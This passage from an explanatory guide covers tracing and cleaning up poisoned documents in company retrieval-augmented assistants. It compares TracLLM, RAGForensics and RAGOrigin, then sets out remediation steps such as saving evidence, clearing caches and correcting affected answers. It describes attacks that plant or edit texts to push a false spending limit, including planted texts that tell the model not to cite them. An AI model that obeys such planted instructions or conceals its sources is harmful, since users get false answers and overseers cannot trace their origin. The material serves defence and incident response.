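TracLLM examines only the texts the model received. To find the five most influential of 50 texts, it divides them into eight groups, scores each group's effect on the answer, and keeps the five with the highest scores. It then splits each of these groups in half and repeats the process until each group contains one text. When two documents caused the answer together, TracLLM found 91% to 95% of the malicious texts with GPT-4o-mini, while testing each text alone found 14% to 36%.

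| Method | Planted texts missed | Errors on genuine texts | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 0–3.2%; 54–87% for refusal attacks | 0.4–2.7% wrongly flagged | Similar to RAGOrigin |
| RAGOrigin | At most 1% | At most 3% wrongly flagged | 1.3–2.2 seconds |
| TracLLM | 11–21% | 11–22% of the texts it names | 96–144 seconds |

The rows come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little. RAGOrigin's times are for parallel runs on a machine with eight graphics processors, and its charges for GPT-4o-mini were at most $0.0004 per wrong answer. TracLLM always names a fixed number of texts. When the attacker had planted only one text, TracLLM found it 92% of the time, but only 18% of the texts it named were malicious.

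Asking the model which documents it used is quicker but unsafe. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o identified 78% to 88% of the planted texts, but only 37% to 55% when those texts also contained instructions not to cite them.

For a company that retrieves five documents per question, RAGOrigin looks like the best check to run next after a text search, because it is fast and also covers documents outside the retrieved set. Detecting Variant C requires a deletion test instead, because the answer contains no false claim for RAGForensics or RAGOrigin to match.

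None of these methods should delete documents automatically. An attacker could report the correct $20,000 limit as a mistake, and the search would then lead to the genuine policy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend human review.

### Cleaning up

Before changing anything, the investigator should save the false document, its version history and its index entry as evidence. The company can then remove the document if the attacker injected it, but should restore the last approved version if the attacker edited an existing one. In variant D, deleting the policy would remove the approval rule along with the false figure.

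If no approved version exists, the investigator has to find the altered words. Cui and Liu's method hides short stretches of text in the saved passages and runs the question again to see whether the wrong answer disappears. This can locate a false sentence without discarding the genuine text around it. The owner should still review the whole document, because the attacker may have made other changes that this question didn't reveal.

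The company then needs to update the index and clear any cached copies, including passages and finished answers. Otherwise the false figure can outlast the document, as happened in *ConfusedPilot*. Conversation histories and saved assistant memories may also contain it.

Next, someone should ask the original question and several rewordings of it, and inspect the texts retrieved each time. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, removing the five texts that TracLLM identified cut the attack success rate from 50% to 7%, close to the 5% recorded without an attack. If the wrong answer remains, another false document may have been retrieved in place of the first. With ten malicious instructions in the input, TracLLM needed an average of 2.1 rounds of removing texts and asking again before the answer changed.

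If the answer stays wrong and no retrieved document supports it, the model is probably the cause. RAGForensics corrects such errors by adding a true text written so that the search will find it. In a company, the document's owner could publish a short, approved statement of the rule.

Other employees may have received the same false answer. The company can use the saved records to list every answer whose retrieved set included the false version. Searching the answers for links to the document would miss variant B, which cites the policy, and searching for "$60,000" would miss variant C, which gives no figure. The people who received those answers need a correction that includes the right limit, because they won't know what to do differently if they only learn that a page was removed.

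The company can find drafts that copied the false claim by searching for the figure together with the rule it describes, and by checking which files the assistant used for each draft. It should also review other documents that the same account created or changed, even if nobody has complained about them.

Finally, the company has to check what people did with the answers. In the running example, finance would review every purchase between $20,000 and $60,000 made since the attacker's page or edit first appeared in a retrieved set.
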